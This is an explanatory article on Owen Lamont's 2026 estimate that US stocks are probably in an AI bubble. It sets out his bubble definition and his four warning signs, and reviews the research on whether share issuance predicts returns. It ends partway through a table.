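# Owen Lamont's 70 percent estimate that US stocks are in an AI bubble

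## What Lamont said, and the terms needed to follow it

In November 2026 the economist Owen Lamont, who manages stock portfolios at the investment firm Acadian Asset Management, told the business magazine Fortune by email that he saw a 70 percent chance that "we are already in an AI bubble in the U.S. stock market" (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*). Fortune published the estimate on 18 November.

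Before making this estimate, Lamont had argued eight times since 2024 that the market was not in a bubble, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble* (2026). In an interview that Fortune (2026) ran on 1 February, he was still saying "there's not a bubble yet". He changed his mind mainly because US companies, after years of buying back their own shares, had begun to sell more shares than they bought back.

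In *We are Not in an AI Bubble*, from January 2026, Lamont defined the "U.S. stock market" as the whole market with each company weighted by its size, so a company worth $4 trillion counts a thousand times as much as one worth $4 billion. He already thought then that a "lunatic fringe" of crypto and meme stocks was outrageously overpriced, but that it was too small to make the whole market a bubble. His definition excludes companies whose shares do not trade publicly. He uses "AI bubble" to mean "a bubble triggered by AI breakthroughs", which can include companies outside AI.

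The estimate is about share prices rather than the merits of the technology. Lamont lists a revolutionary invention and spectacular profit growth among the preconditions of a bubble, so AI could do everything its makers promise and investors could still be paying too much for shares. The estimate also doesn't include a date for a fall in prices.

Lamont earned his doctorate in economics at MIT in 1994 and has taught at Princeton, Chicago, Yale and Harvard, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Owen Lamont*. His academic papers deal with stock and bond returns and with short selling, according to NBER's *Featured Researcher*. Short selling means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. His field is behavioral finance, the study of how investors' mistakes move prices. He came to it gradually, and told Fortune that in the mid-1990s he thought the market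 was mostly efficient. In 1996 his research argued that US stocks were overvalued, and over the next few years the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, doubled while the technology-heavy Nasdaq tripled.

Lamont joined Acadian in 2023 and writes its blog, Owenomics. Acadian invests clients' money in the markets he comments on, and one of his posts carries a note that he or the firm may hold shares in the companies he discusses. His firm's stake in those markets is a reason to check his figures.

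### Shares, issuance and price ratios

Lamont's argument depends on a few stock-market terms. The examples below use an invented company with 1,000 shares at $50 each, except the one for net issuance, which is a total across many companies.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share | One of the equal parts that make up the ownership of a company | Someone with 10 of the 1,000 shares owns 1 percent |
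| Market capitalization | Share price times number of shares | $50 × 1,000 = $50,000 |
| IPO (initial public offering) | The first sale of a company's shares on a public exchange | The founders hold 800 shares; the company creates 200 more and sells them at $50, raising $10,000 |
| Buyback | A company's purchase of its own shares, which reduces the number in investors' hands | The company spends $2,500 on 50 shares, and 950 remain |
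| Net issuance | The value of shares companies add to the market minus the value they buy back | Companies add $300 of shares and buy back $400, so net issuance is −$100 |
| CAPE (cyclically adjusted price/earnings ratio) | Price divided by ten years' average inflation-adjusted earnings | A $50 price over average earnings of $2 a share gives 25 |
| Forward P/E | Price divided by the earnings analysts expect over the coming year | A $50 price over expected earnings of $2.50 a share gives 20 |

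Earnings are profits, and both ratios show how many dollars an investor pays for one dollar of yearly profit. CAPE, which the economist Robert Shiller made famous, averages profits over past years to even out good and bad ones, but it can make a fast-growing company look expensive because the average includes years when the company was smaller. Forward P/E uses analysts' forecasts of profits, so it can mislead if those forecasts are wrong.

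Earnings can also mislead, because US accounting rules require companies to count paper gains on certain shares they own in other companies as profit. Acadian Asset Management's *Waiter, there's a P in my E* (2026) cites Amazon, which reported net income of $30.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and had $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains from its stake in the AI company Anthropic. When rising share prices raise profits this way, a price/earnings ratio based on reported profits understates how high share prices are relative to profits from the ordinary business.

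When a company lists, Lamont's method adds its full market value to net issuance, not only the cash it raises, as Lichtenberg notes. The invented company's IPO would count as $50,000, although investors handed over $10,000. His 2026 figures compare share sales with buybacks alone and leave out dividends, the cash that companies pay out to their shareholders. *No we are not in a bubble yet* (Lamont 2024) used a harder test, which was whether the money companies raised from shareholders exceeded buybacks and dividends together.

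He usually gives the result as a percentage of total market capitalization. If all shares together are worth $1,000 and net issuance over a year is $30, the figure is 3 percent. Using a percentage makes a year in the 1990s comparable with 2026, when the market is many times larger.

### What counts as a bubble

Lamont defines a bubble as a self-sustaining rise in prices that results in "the speculative trading of an obviously overvalued asset". He gave this definition in March 2024 and repeated it word for word in January 2026. He breaks it into three necessary ingredients.

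One ingredient is overvaluation, with prices so high that an unusually large share of people in the market think they are too high. Another is a feedback loop, in which early price rises cause further ones as people expect past gains to continue, newcomers arrive, and optimistic stories spread from person to person. In *Speculative Asset Prices*, Shiller calls the spread of these stories psychological contagion and puts it at the center of his own definition of a bubble. The remaining ingredient is speculative trading, in which volume is unusually heavy because many buyers think the asset is overpriced but plan to sell it soon to someone who will pay more.

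So a price chart cannot show whether a market is in a bubble. Lamont imagines a market that doubles in a day out of euphoria, with nobody trading because everyone is equally euphoric, and then halves a year later out of despair. He does not call this a bubble, even though prices are irrational and collapse, because there is no sequence of rises and no trading. The Chinese stock market doubled in one day in May 1992, and he does not count that as a bubble either. He also does not accept that a bubble must end in a crash. He says overvalued assets do worse than others on average, but any single case may turn out differently.

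The definition distinguishes a bubble from overvaluation and a boom, two things commentators often confuse with it. "Overvalued" means only that the price is too high. Every bubble is overvalued, but a market can be overvalued without the feedback loop or the speculative trading. A boom is a rise in share prices alongside improving revenue and profits. Most stock market bubbles are also booms, and Lamont says a boom becomes a bubble when prices reach unreasonable levels and many people knowingly buy at those prices.

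Many people use "AI bubble" to mean that companies are overspending on AI. Lamont rejects this usage, writing that "overbuilding" is not a synonym for "bubble". He compared building data centers to drilling for oil, a costly gamble that may be sensible even if some wells come up dry. He told Fortune that the companies might well be building too many data centers without their shares being overvalued today. But he also treats very heavy investment as one indicator that a market is overvalued, since such waves have historically been poor times to buy stocks.

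### Fama's objection

Some economists would stop using the word "bubble". The best known is Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics and is associated with the efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect the available information. Lamont quotes a 2010 interview in which Fama said of bubbles, "I don't think they have any meaning." Fama complained that people apply the word to any price that went up and then down. *Are we in an AI bubble?* (Guo, 2026) replays a 2013 recording in which he says the word "drives me nuts".

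In his Nobel lecture, Fama defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". By that definition, anyone who says there is a bubble must be able to predict its end, and Fama holds that no statistical test has done so.

Lamont concedes the point about sloppiness, and his examples of things that are not bubbles are largely an answer to it. But he replaces the requirement of a predictable decline with conditions that an observer can look for while prices are still rising: what investors believe, how much they trade, and who is entering the market. The two men are therefore partly arguing about different things. The change also makes Lamont's claim harder to refute, because shares could keep rising through 2027 without proving that November 2026 was not a bubble.

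Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested Fama's objection in *Bubbles for Fama*. They studied the 40 cases since 1928 in which a US industry's shares had at least doubled within two years and had also beaten the market by 100 percentage points. Fama was right about average returns, since the industries did about as well as the rest of the market over the two years after such a rise. But the more an industry had beaten the market, the more likely it was to crash, defined as a fall of 40 percent within two years. The probability of a crash was 20 percent after an industry had beaten the market by 50 percentage points, 53 percent after 100 and 80 percent after 150. Features other than price, such as share issuance, helped distinguish the rises that ended in a crash from those that continued.

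That is decent support for Lamont's general approach, but it has limits. There are only forty cases, and several belong to the same episode, such as the dot-com boom. The cases are also industries, whereas Lamont is judging the whole US market, which has returned more than 100 percent in two years only three times since 1925. Timing is hard even when the diagnosis is right. In the 21 cases that crashed, prices rose another 30 percent on average after the doubling first showed up in the data, and peaked an average of six months after it. Robin Greenwood, asked in January 2026 to apply the findings to AI stocks, told Guo he would call it "early bubble", but did not treat the clues as conclusive.

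### The four signs

To decide whether a market meets his definition, Lamont asks four questions, which he calls the Four Horsemen of the Bubble Apocalypse. Lamont put them in January 2026 much as he had in March 2024:

- Overvaluation: are prices unreasonably high by historical norms and in the opinion of experts?
- Bubble beliefs: do unusually many people in the market say that prices are too high but likely to rise further?
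- Issuance: are existing and newly listed companies selling unusually large amounts of shares, and buying back unusually little?
- Inflows: are unusually many new participants entering the market?

These symptoms only partly match the definition. Overvaluation appears in both. Bubble beliefs motivate the speculative trading in the definition, and the arrival of new participants is one part of the feedback loop. The definition does not include issuance, the sign that changed Lamont's mind in 2026. He treats issuance as evidence about the other symptoms because he thinks companies sell shares when the price is too high. Issuance is also tied to inflows, because newcomers can buy shares only if somebody sells, and companies are among the sellers.

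Lamont has never offered a formula for combining the answers. In 2024 he was certain that a bubble needs more than one of the four signs, but he didn't know whether it needs all four. By January 2026 he was giving more weight to overvaluation and issuance than to the other two, because he found those two easier to measure and to compare across time.

### Who the "smart money" is

Lamont laid out his evidence on issuance in *The smart money is selling equity*, a November 2026 post from Acadian Asset Management. Lamont uses "smart money" to mean companies selling their own shares, although the term usually refers to professional investors such as hedge funds.

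In *Bubble Watch, Part 1*, Lamont defines smart money as anyone who rationally uses all available information to profit from trading, and "dumb money" as everyone else, including index funds and people who trade for fun. Some hedge funds and short sellers qualify as smart money. But he thinks companies are arguably the best players in the market, and unlike hedge funds, they can create new shares when buyers are overpaying. A hedge fund that sees the same overpricing may buy, hoping to profit from the rise and sell before prices fall. In a bubble, then, some of the smart money can be buying while companies sell.

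Fund managers' behavior is separate evidence from Lamont's issuance figure. Lichtenberg reports that in Bank of America's November survey, their net overweight in technology stocks, a measure of how far they favor the sector, fell from 37 percent to 12 percent, the largest one-month drop since June 2006. This shift does not affect the issuance figure, because only sales by the company itself add to the supply of shares. The number of shares stays the same when a fund sells to another investor or an executive sells from a personal holding.

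Companies also sell shares because they need the money, and in 2026 the largest technology companies had data centers to pay for. Asked whether the year's sellers were exploiting high prices or funding construction, Lamont told Fortune, "I'm not sure. Could be both."

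## Why a company selling its own shares may signal high prices

A company can make money for its existing shareholders by selling new shares when the price is too high. Lamont illustrated this in November 2025 with an imaginary company that owns 100 carrots worth $1 each and has 100 shares, so each share is worth $1. Overexcited investors bid the price up to $2. The company sells them 100 new shares for $200 and buys 200 more carrots. It now has 300 carrots and 200 shares, or $1.50 of carrots per share. When the price returns to the value of the carrots, the original shareholders are 50 cents a share better off. Their $50 gain comes from the new shareholders, who paid $2 for shares worth $1.50.

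A buyback has the same effect when the price is too low. Suppose gloomy investors push the price of the original company down to 50 cents. The company sells 25 carrots and uses the $25 to buy back 50 shares. That leaves 75 carrots and 50 shares, or $1.50 a share again. This time the gain comes at the expense of the shareholders who sold too cheaply.

Lamont gives real examples of companies selling overpriced shares and buying back underpriced ones. In April 2025 investors were paying about $2 for every $1 of Bitcoin inside certain listed companies, so those companies sold shares and bought more Bitcoin. In 2022 the Dutch company Prosus owned $134 billion of shares in the Chinese internet company Tencent, but investors valued Prosus at less than that. Prosus sold Tencent shares and bought back its own.

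Lamont acknowledges that the argument assumes managers work for the shareholders who stay. It also assumes that managers spend the money sensibly. If the carrot company had spent its $200 on things worth only $100, it would have had $200 of assets and 200 shares, and the original shareholders would have gained nothing.

Lamont watches what companies do because executives nearly always describe their own shares as cheap. He cites research by the economist John Graham, who found that more than 80 percent of chief financial officers called their stock undervalued in 2000, during the dot-com bubble. Steve Ballmer, then president of Microsoft, was a rare exception. In September 1999, he called the overvaluation of technology stocks, including Microsoft's, absurd. Microsoft was issuing a lot of shares at the time.

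Share prices usually fall when a company announces a sale of its shares and rise when it announces a buyback. Lamont says they move too little, so investors who buy from an issuing company go on earning poor returns for years. If a sale only revealed information that investors lacked, the price would drop on the announcement and returns would be normal afterwards. So although executives may know things about their companies that investors don't, Lamont doesn't think this is the main reason issuance matters.

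### Why a company can keep selling when short sellers cannot

Short sellers can also profit from an overpriced share, and they add to the supply that optimists can buy. If a company has 66 million shares and short sellers borrow 10 million of them and sell them to new buyers, investors hold 76 million. But short sellers have to return the borrowed shares, so they lose money as the price rises, with no limit on the loss. Someone who shorts 10 million shares at $4 and sees the price reach $304 has lost $3 billion. A company that sells 10 million new shares at $4 has missed a much better price, but it has no loss to cover because it doesn't have to return any shares.

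Lamont's example is GameStop, a video game retailer whose shares became a craze among small investors in January 2021. The company had been buying back shares, and its share count fell from 66 million at the start of 2020 to 65 million in the middle of the year, when the price was around $4. By the end of 2020 the company had about 70 million shares and the price was almost $19. In January the price went above $300. Short sellers took heavy losses and bought shares to close their positions, which removed the supply created by short selling just when the price was highest. GameStop sold more shares and ended 2021 with about 76 million. From the end of 2021 until Lamont wrote in November 2025, its shares did much worse than the S&P 500.

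GameStop's share count rose, as Lamont's theory predicts, but only by about 17 percent from its low in mid-2020, while the price rose more than seventyfold. Lamont blames regulation, which makes it hard to issue shares quickly, and notes that in 2021 the cinema chain AMC faced a hard limit on how many shares it could create. So a lack of share sales in the early months of a craze is weak evidence that prices are reasonable.

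Lamont cites two studies of how companies respond to demand for their shares. In 2008, Andrea Frazzini and Lamont found that when individual investors put $10 billion into a group of stocks through mutual funds, the companies issued about $3 billion of stock. Marco Sammon and John Shim found a larger response to index funds, which buy whatever is in an index regardless of price. When those funds wanted an extra 1 percent of a company's shares, the company supplied 0.69 percent on average. Companies evidently sell to buyers who have no view on the price as well as to buyers who are too optimistic.

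### Measuring one company's issuance

A company can issue shares to employees, use them to pay for another company, sell them for cash and buy others back, all in the same year. Lamont prefers to measure the net effect as the percentage change in the number of shares outstanding, meaning the shares that investors hold, over one to five years. The count has to be adjusted for stock splits. In a two-for-one split, each share becomes two shares worth half as much each, so the number doubles although the company has sold nothing.

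Kent Daniel and Sheridan Titman proposed another measure in 2006, called composite share issuance. It compares the growth in a company's market capitalization with the return its shareholders earned:

composite issuance = log(market capitalization now ÷ market capitalization before) − log(1 + total return)

The total return includes dividends. If a company's value has grown faster than its shareholders' wealth, the difference must have come from new shares.

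Suppose a company starts the year with 1,000 shares at $50, so it is worth $50,000. During the year it issues 100 shares and pays no dividend, and the share price rises to $60. The company is now worth $66,000. The log growth in its value is log(1.32), or 0.278, and the log return is log(1.20), or 0.182. The difference is 0.095, or log(1.10), which reflects the 10 percent increase in shares.

If the company had also paid a dividend of $2 a share, the total return would have been 24 percent and composite issuance only 0.063. Daniel and Titman's measure treats dividends like buybacks, because both move cash from the company to its shareholders. Leaving dividends out of the return gives the same answer as the share count.

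Both measures show how much a company issued, but not why. Lamont cites work by Eugene Fama and Kenneth French, who found in 2005 that mergers paid for in stock contributed most to issuance, followed by executive pay. Public sales of new shares by listed companies contributed less. Shares given to employees may reflect a pay policy set years earlier and be weak evidence of what managers think of today's price.

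### What happened to investors who bought from companies

Poor returns on new listings are an old finding. In *Waiting for the IPO wave*, Lamont quotes the economist George Stigler, who reported in 1963 that buyers of new issues fell about a fifth behind the market in the first year and roughly another fifth behind it later. In 1991 Jay Ritter of the University of Florida proposed that investors are periodically too optimistic about young growth companies, and that companies list while the optimism lasts. Lamont still uses this explanation, and he says that new listings do even worse when many companies list at the same time.

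These results depend on the price the investor pays. The home-rental company Airbnb went public in December 2020 at an offer price of $68 and closed its first day at $144.71. Three years later the shares were at $142.91, while the S&P 500 had risen more than 25 percent. Investors who bought at the first day's closing price had a small loss, but those who received shares at the offer price had doubled their money. Economists usually measure IPO underperformance from the first day's closing price.

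The pattern extends beyond new listings. Mark Bradshaw, Scott Richardson and Richard Sloan compared companies that had issued shares with companies that had bought them back. In Lamont's summary of their 2006 paper, the issuers did much worse than other stocks over the following years and the repurchasers did modestly better. A large sale is therefore a stronger signal than a large buyback.

Lamont also cites Jeffrey Pontiff and Artemiza Woodgate (2008), who found that net issuance predicted long-term returns. In 2020, Daniel, David Hirshleifer and Lin Sun built a model of stock returns from just two signals, with net issuance as the long-term one. It predicted returns at least as well as more elaborate models based on measures such as valuation and profitability. They suggest that issuance captures many kinds of mispricing because managers can sell shares to take advantage of whatever mistake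 investors are making about their company. Lamont says he would choose issuance if he could use only one signal to predict long-term returns.

Other researchers dispute part of this evidence, especially for IPOs. Ritter (2003), in a handbook chapter on how companies issue securities, called IPOs' long-run underperformance "contentious". Schultz (2003), in *Pseudo Market Timing and the Long‐Run Underperformance of IPOs*, showed that if more companies list after prices have risen, new listings could appear to underperform even if nobody could predict returns.

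A small example shows how. Suppose that every year, by pure chance, new listings either all beat the market by 10 percentage points or all trail it by 10. One company lists at the start. If it does well in the first year, three more companies list. If it does badly, none do. A researcher later averages the results of all the companies over their first year of trading. There are four equally likely histories:

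| Result in year one | Result in year two | Number of listings | Average first-year result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +10 | 4 | +10 |
| +10 | −10 | 4 | −5 |
| −10 | +10 | 1 | −10 |
| −10 | −10 | 1 | −10 |

The average is negative in three of the four histories, although every company had an even chance of beating the market. Good results attract more listings, and if the next year is bad, the poor results of those new listings outweigh the earlier success. Bad results stop the listings, so the average stays negative. The researcher sees only one history and will probably conclude that companies listed at the wrong time for investors. Schultz ran simulations based on data from 1973 to 1997 and found that this effect could produce significant underperformance in a typical history.

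The problem arises because the researcher weights every listing equally, so years with many listings dominate. The alternative is to weight every month or year equally, which economists call calendar time. *The Really Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (Gompers and Lerner, 2001) did this for US listings from 1935 to 1976. It found some underperformance when following each company from its listing date, but in calendar time the new listings returned as much as the market. Magnus Dahlquist and Frank de Jong disagreed with Schultz in *Pseudo Market Timing*, using theory and simulations to argue that the effect was unlikely to explain the underperformance.

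The general finding about issuance is therefore better supported than the one about IPOs. Lamont's measure covers mergers, employee shares and buybacks by thousands of established companies, and does not depend on how one averages a few years with many new listings.

### From single stocks to the whole market

All these studies compare companies with each other or with the market. They can show that companies which sell shares do worse than those which don't, but not that the whole market will do badly when many companies sell, because if every stock were equally overpriced, issuers would not lag the average. Lamont's bubble estimate depends on the claim about the whole market. He points out that each of the five largest US companies had increased its share count in the year to December 1999, which would make sense if the whole market was overpriced, but this is a single episode.

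The best-known test over a longer period is Baker and Wurgler's *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns*, published in 2000. For each year from 1927 to 1996, they added up the shares and bonds that US companies had issued and calculated what fraction was shares. If companies issue $21 billion of shares and $79 billion of bonds, this equity share is 0.21, about the average for the period. Companies raise more money of every kind when they have more to invest in, so Baker and Wurgler divided by total issuance to see which kind companies preferred.

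They then looked at the market's return in the following year, after inflation and with each company weighted by size. The market returned an average of 14 percent after years when the equity share was in its lowest quarter (below 0.14), and lost an average of 6 percent after years when it was in its highest quarter (above 0.27). The relationship was about as strong in the second half of the period as in the first. It lasted about two years, and by the third year returns were almost the same whether the equity share had been high or low.

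Companies as a group had tended to raise more of their funding by selling shares before bad years for the market, but the equity share explained only about 12 percent of the variation in the next year's returns.

Baker and Wurgler considered whether this could happen without any mispricing. Companies that issue shares instead of bonds have less debt, which makes their shares less risky and should lower the return investors require. But new issues are so small relative to existing companies that this could account for less than a twentieth of the effect. Investors may also sometimes accept lower returns for good reasons, and companies may respond by issuing shares to pay for new investment. In that case high investment should also come before low returns, and in their data it did not. They also noted that the equity share sometimes predicted a market loss, which is hard to explain if investors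 are rational, because rational investors would not hold risky shares expecting to lose money. They concluded that managers were timing an inefficient market.

Unlike the figure Lamont uses, the equity share ignores buybacks and depends on how much companies borrow. Baker and Wurgler found that subtracting buybacks made little difference in their period, but the dependence on borrowing became a problem later. Bond issuance grew almost fivefold between 1983 and 1988, so the equity share fell even when companies were selling plenty of stock. At the end of 1999, just before the dot-com crash, it was only 0.14, too low to count as a warning by Baker and Wurgler's averages.

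### The dispute over five bad years

Butler, Grullon and Weston (2005) argued in *Can Managers Forecast Aggregate Market Returns?* that Schultz's idea, applied to the whole market, explained Baker and Wurgler's result. If companies sell shares after prices have risen, sales will be high just before any fall, and in a short historical record this can look like foresight.

They supported this by removing 1929, 1930, 1931, 1973 and 1974 from the data. They reasoned that nobody could have predicted the Great Crash or the oil crisis, so share sales before those events cannot have been skillful timing. Without those years, the equity share was no longer a statistically significant predictor of returns.

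Baker, Taliaferro and Wurgler (2006), in *Predicting Returns with Managerial Decision Variables*, measured the size of the bias directly. They described the market with two equations:

return this year = a + b × (equity share last year) + u

equity share this year = c + d × (equity share last year) + v

Here u and v are the unpredictable parts of each. If companies sell more shares when the market rises, u and v move together, and an estimate of b will tend to be too low even if its true value is zero. The bias in b is approximately

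−(covariance of u and v ÷ variance of v) × (1 + 3d) ÷ T

where T is the number of years. So the bias is large when companies respond strongly to the year's returns, when issuance stays high or low for a long time (d is close to 1), and when there are few years of data. With 75 years and a d of about 0.5, the last part of the formula, (1 + 3d) ÷ T, is only about 0.03.

They checked this by simulating 50,000 histories in which issuance had no power to predict returns. In the real data, a rise of one standard deviation in the equity share was followed by a return 6.44 percentage points lower. The average effect in the simulations was 0.11 points, less than 2 percent of the real one, and an effect as large as the real one appeared only 0.6 percent of the time. Even when they assumed that issuance moved in perfect step with returns, the bias explained only about 12 percent of the effect. They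 could reproduce all of it only by cutting the data to ten years and exaggerating the other conditions.

This answers the claim that the result is a statistical illusion, but the problem of the five years remains. In *Pseudo Market Timing and Predictive Regressions*, an earlier version of the reply, Baker, Taliaferro and Wurgler (2004) confirmed that dropping those years reduces the effect from 6.44 points to 2.73. They objected that the years include five of the seven worst returns in the data, and that removing the observations that best fit a theory will weaken almost any relationship. When they also dropped five more years containing surprises, such as Pearl Harbor and the 1987 crash, the effect rose to 4.86 points but was only marginally significant.

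Baker and colleagues' own figures show that more than half of the effect comes from two episodes. They are right that a test of whether companies sell before crashes can't leave out the crashes. Bubbles are rare, so it is unsurprising that a few episodes account for much of the effect, but this means that the 75 years of data contain much less evidence about bubbles than one might expect from so long a period.

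### Could an investor have used it at the time?

A relationship that appears in 75 years of data may not have helped anyone who had only the earlier part of that data. Economists test this by forecasting each year's or month's return using only earlier data, then comparing the result with a forecast that assumes the market will earn its past average. Butler and colleagues reported that the equity share did poorly on this test.

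Baker and colleagues replied that the real-time test was irrelevant to their question, which was whether managers had sold shares before bad years. That can be judged in hindsight, and managers could have timed the market well even if outsiders could not have profited from watching them. This is a fair defense of their paper, but Lamont cannot use it. He is an outsider using companies' share sales to judge the market now, so the real-time test matters for his argument.

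Baker and colleagues ran their own real-time test. From 1940 on, forecasts using the equity share had a typical error 0.40 percentage points smaller than forecasts using the past average. This improvement is small compared with the standard deviation of annual returns, which was about 20 percentage points. The equity share performed poorly after 1975, but they got better results for those years by comparing each year's share sales with the average of the previous five, which avoids the distortion from bond issuance.

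Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, put many proposed predictors through the same tests. They forecast the equity premium, here the return on stocks minus the interest rate on short-term government debt. One of their predictors is close to Lamont's measure of net issuance. They calculated it for companies on the New York Stock Exchange as

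net issuance = market capitalization now − market capitalization a year ago × (1 + return without dividends)

and divided the result by market capitalization. If the market was worth $1,000 a year ago, has returned 10 percent and is now worth $1,130, net issuance is $30. This is the market-wide version of the calculation for one company, and like Lamont's figure it counts the full value of a newly listed company. They also tested Baker and Wurgler's equity share. Their overall verdict was that most predictors had done poorly for 30 years and would not have helped an investor time the market.

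In *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, John Campbell and Samuel Thompson had replied to an earlier draft. They found that predictors that worked over the full history generally forecast returns better in real time than the past average did, once the forecaster imposed sensible restrictions. Their finding supports predictors that still work over the full history, but net issuance no longer clearly does.

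Welch, Goyal and Zafirov extended the data to 2020 in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*. The table below gives their results for net issuance and for two annual versions of the equity share. A negative coefficient means lower returns followed higher issuance, as Lamont's theory predicts. A negative real-time score means the forecasts were less accurate than the past average. The monthly and annual coefficients are not comparable in size.

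| Predictor | Coefficient, first half of the data | Coefficient, second half | Real-time score (out-of-sample R², percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net issuance, monthly | −0.64 | −0.09 | −0.48 |
| Equity share, annual, one version | −8.05 | +2.03 | −15.68 |
| Equity share, annual, another version | −8.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 |

All three predictors worked in the first half of the data, but in the second half they had almost no effect or the opposite one. Over the full period, one version of the equity share was still statistically significant, but net issuance was not. None forecast better than the past average in real time. The final version of the study, *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024), used data to the end of 2021 and found that only a small number of predictors still performed reasonably well.

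These results count against using issuance as a routine forecast of the market. They are less damaging to Lamont's use of it, because he looks for unusually high issuance and combines it with other signs, while a test that weights every month equally mostly measures ordinary times. In Baker and Wurgler's data, the large companies that dominate the market did badly mainly after the years when the equity share was highest, and their returns differed less after the other years. But there have been few years with such high equity shares, so the data can barely test a claim that holds only in extreme cases. The evidence that issuance predicts returns is also considerably better for single companies than for the market, and Lamont's estimate is about the market.

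### When companies sell for other reasons

The clearest false alarms come from companies that need cash. After the 2008 financial crisis, banks sold new shares at very low prices to cover losses and rebuild their capital, not to take advantage of optimistic buyers. An investor who read those sales as a sign of an expensive market would have avoided shares when they were cheap.

Recent prices help to tell such cases apart. Companies exploiting optimism sell shares after the price has risen, as GameStop did, while the banks sold after their shares had collapsed. Recent prices don't help when a company's share price is high and it also needs a great deal of money, as with the large technology companies in 2026.

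New listings can also cluster because the law has changed. Many cannabis companies joined the US and Canadian markets in 2018 and 2019 as legal acceptance of the drug grew. Lamont accepts that the wave had a cause unrelated to prices, but notes that somebody still had to buy the shares, which later fell by more than 70 percent. A single large sale may be even weaker evidence of high prices. The oil company Saudi Aramco held the world's largest IPO in 2019, and Lamont thinks the company had its own motives and that the sale was little guide to how expensive the market was.

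Even when issuance points to a bubble, it can come years before the peak. Lamont dates the retail craze in Japanese stocks from the listing of the telephone company NTT in February 1987, and that bubble lasted until early 1990. The web browser company Netscape went public in August 1995, and the US market peaked more than four years later.

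## March 2024 to early 2026: why Lamont kept saying there was no bubble

In March 2024, Lamont asked whether the US stock market was in an AI bubble and answered, "No, not even close." He thought it had more in common with 1995 than with 2000. Over the next two years he came to see three of his four signs, but he went on saying no because companies weren't selling shares. The Irish Times counts eight denials, and the total is higher if one includes passing remarks in posts on other subjects. In four of the posts he gave a reading of every sign:

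| Date | Overvaluation | Bubble beliefs | Issuance | Inflows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Faint | No | No | No | Not even close |
| July 2024 | Expensive, not extreme | Emerging | No | No | Getting close |
| November 2024 | Maybe | Yes | No | Unsure | Near |
| January 2026 | Plausibly | Yes | No | Yes | Not yet |

### The tests he set in March 2024

Lamont wrote down what he would need to see before he started to think there was a bubble:

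- Overvaluation: distinguished professors of economics or finance declare the market overvalued, as many did in 2000. He guessed that prices would have to rise another 50 to 100 percent before this happened.
- Bubble beliefs: at least 65 percent of individual investors in a survey by the Yale School of Management say that share prices are too high. The latest figure was 47 percent, close to the long-run average of 43.
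- Issuance: over 12 months, companies raise more cash from shareholders than they pay out in dividends and buybacks. In March 2024 they were paying out more than they raised.
- Inflows: there is clear evidence of buying by people or institutions that were not in the stock market before. He gave no number, because newcomers arrive by a different route each time. They used mutual funds in the 1990s and bought stocks and options directly in 2021.

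Lamont published these tests in advance, so readers can check whether he later changed his standards. But only the tests for bubble beliefs and issuance are exact, and he later said he chose the 65 percent figure arbitrarily.

He also estimated the chance of a bubble in the next five years. He counted three US bubbles in a hundred years, peaking in 1929, 2000 and 2021, which makes the chance of one in any five-year period about 15 percent (3 ÷ 100 × 5). Because of the excitement about AI, he supposed the chance was now two or three times as high, or 30 to 45 percent. The multiplier was a guess, and Lamont admits that fewer economists would call 2021 a bubble. Without 2021, the same reasoning gives 20 to 30 percent.

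Lamont's *Scenes from a bubble*, from about the same time, described what ordinary life might be like if a bubble came. In one scene, an Uber driver makes $10,000 from options on Nvidia shares during a 20-minute ride.

### Choosing the experts

The test for overvaluation depends on which professors' opinions count. In *Are we in a bubble?*, published in April 2024, Lamont named 16 economists he would trust, including Shiller, Ritter, Greenwood, Campbell, Baker and Wurgler. He called them the Flagrantly Overvalued Market Committee, a play on the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. He left out brokers and investment bankers, because they earn more when prices and trading are high, and anyone who always gives the same forecast.

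Lamont looked for public statements from the 16 experts rather than polling them, and found them for two. Jeremy Siegel of Wharton had said in March that the market was not in a bubble. Aswath Damodaran of New York University expected stocks to return 4.6 percentage points a year more than short-term government debt, compared with about 2 points in 1999. Lamont concluded from these that the experts did not think the market was overvalued, although he had no statements from the other 14.

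Relying on professors' public views became a problem within three months. When Lamont talked to academic economists in mid-July 2024, almost all told him the market was overvalued, some adding "of course", but their published views were much calmer. Lamont (2024), in *Getting bubbly*, attributed the difference to the slow pace of academic research. If he is right, a test based on what professors say publicly will tend to detect a bubble late.

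### July 2024: "getting close"

In his July post, Lamont changed his verdict from "not even close" to "getting close", mainly because of the Yale survey. The share of investors calling the market overvalued had risen from 47 to 61 percent in six months, while 75 percent expected the market to go up over the next year.

Prices were also high, with CAPE at 35.5, and it had been higher only around the bubbles of 1999 and 2021. But Lamont also compared shares with bonds, because high share prices are easier to justify when bonds pay little. Dividing 1 by CAPE gives earnings of 2.8 percent of the share price. Subtracting the inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year government bonds, then about 1.6 percent, leaves 1.2 percent. This difference, which Shiller calls the excess CAPE yield, is a rough measure of the equity premium.

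In July 1999 the excess CAPE yield was −0.5 percent, so investors could expect to do better in bonds than in stocks. In November 2021 it was 3.1 percent. CAPE was higher then than in July 2024, but interest rates were so low that one could argue stocks were fairly priced. The excess CAPE yield in July 2024 was between these two figures, and closer to the 1999 one.

Lamont still saw no rush of new shares and no obvious wave of new investors. He guessed that the market was in the equivalent of 1997 and called this guess "wildly irresponsible".

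### Late 2024: bubble beliefs arrive

By October 2024 the Yale survey had passed Lamont's 65 percent threshold. In *Bubble beliefs*, published that November, he reported that 71.5 percent of investors thought prices were too high, the second-highest monthly figure on record. At the same time, 69.2 percent expected the market to rise.

Yale publishes the answers to the two questions separately, so nobody can see directly how many people gave both answers. But the two percentages add up to 140.7, so at least 40.7 percent of investors must have thought that the market was overvalued and would still go up. The same arithmetic gives a minimum for other dates:

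| Date | Market will rise (%) | Prices too high (%) | Both, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
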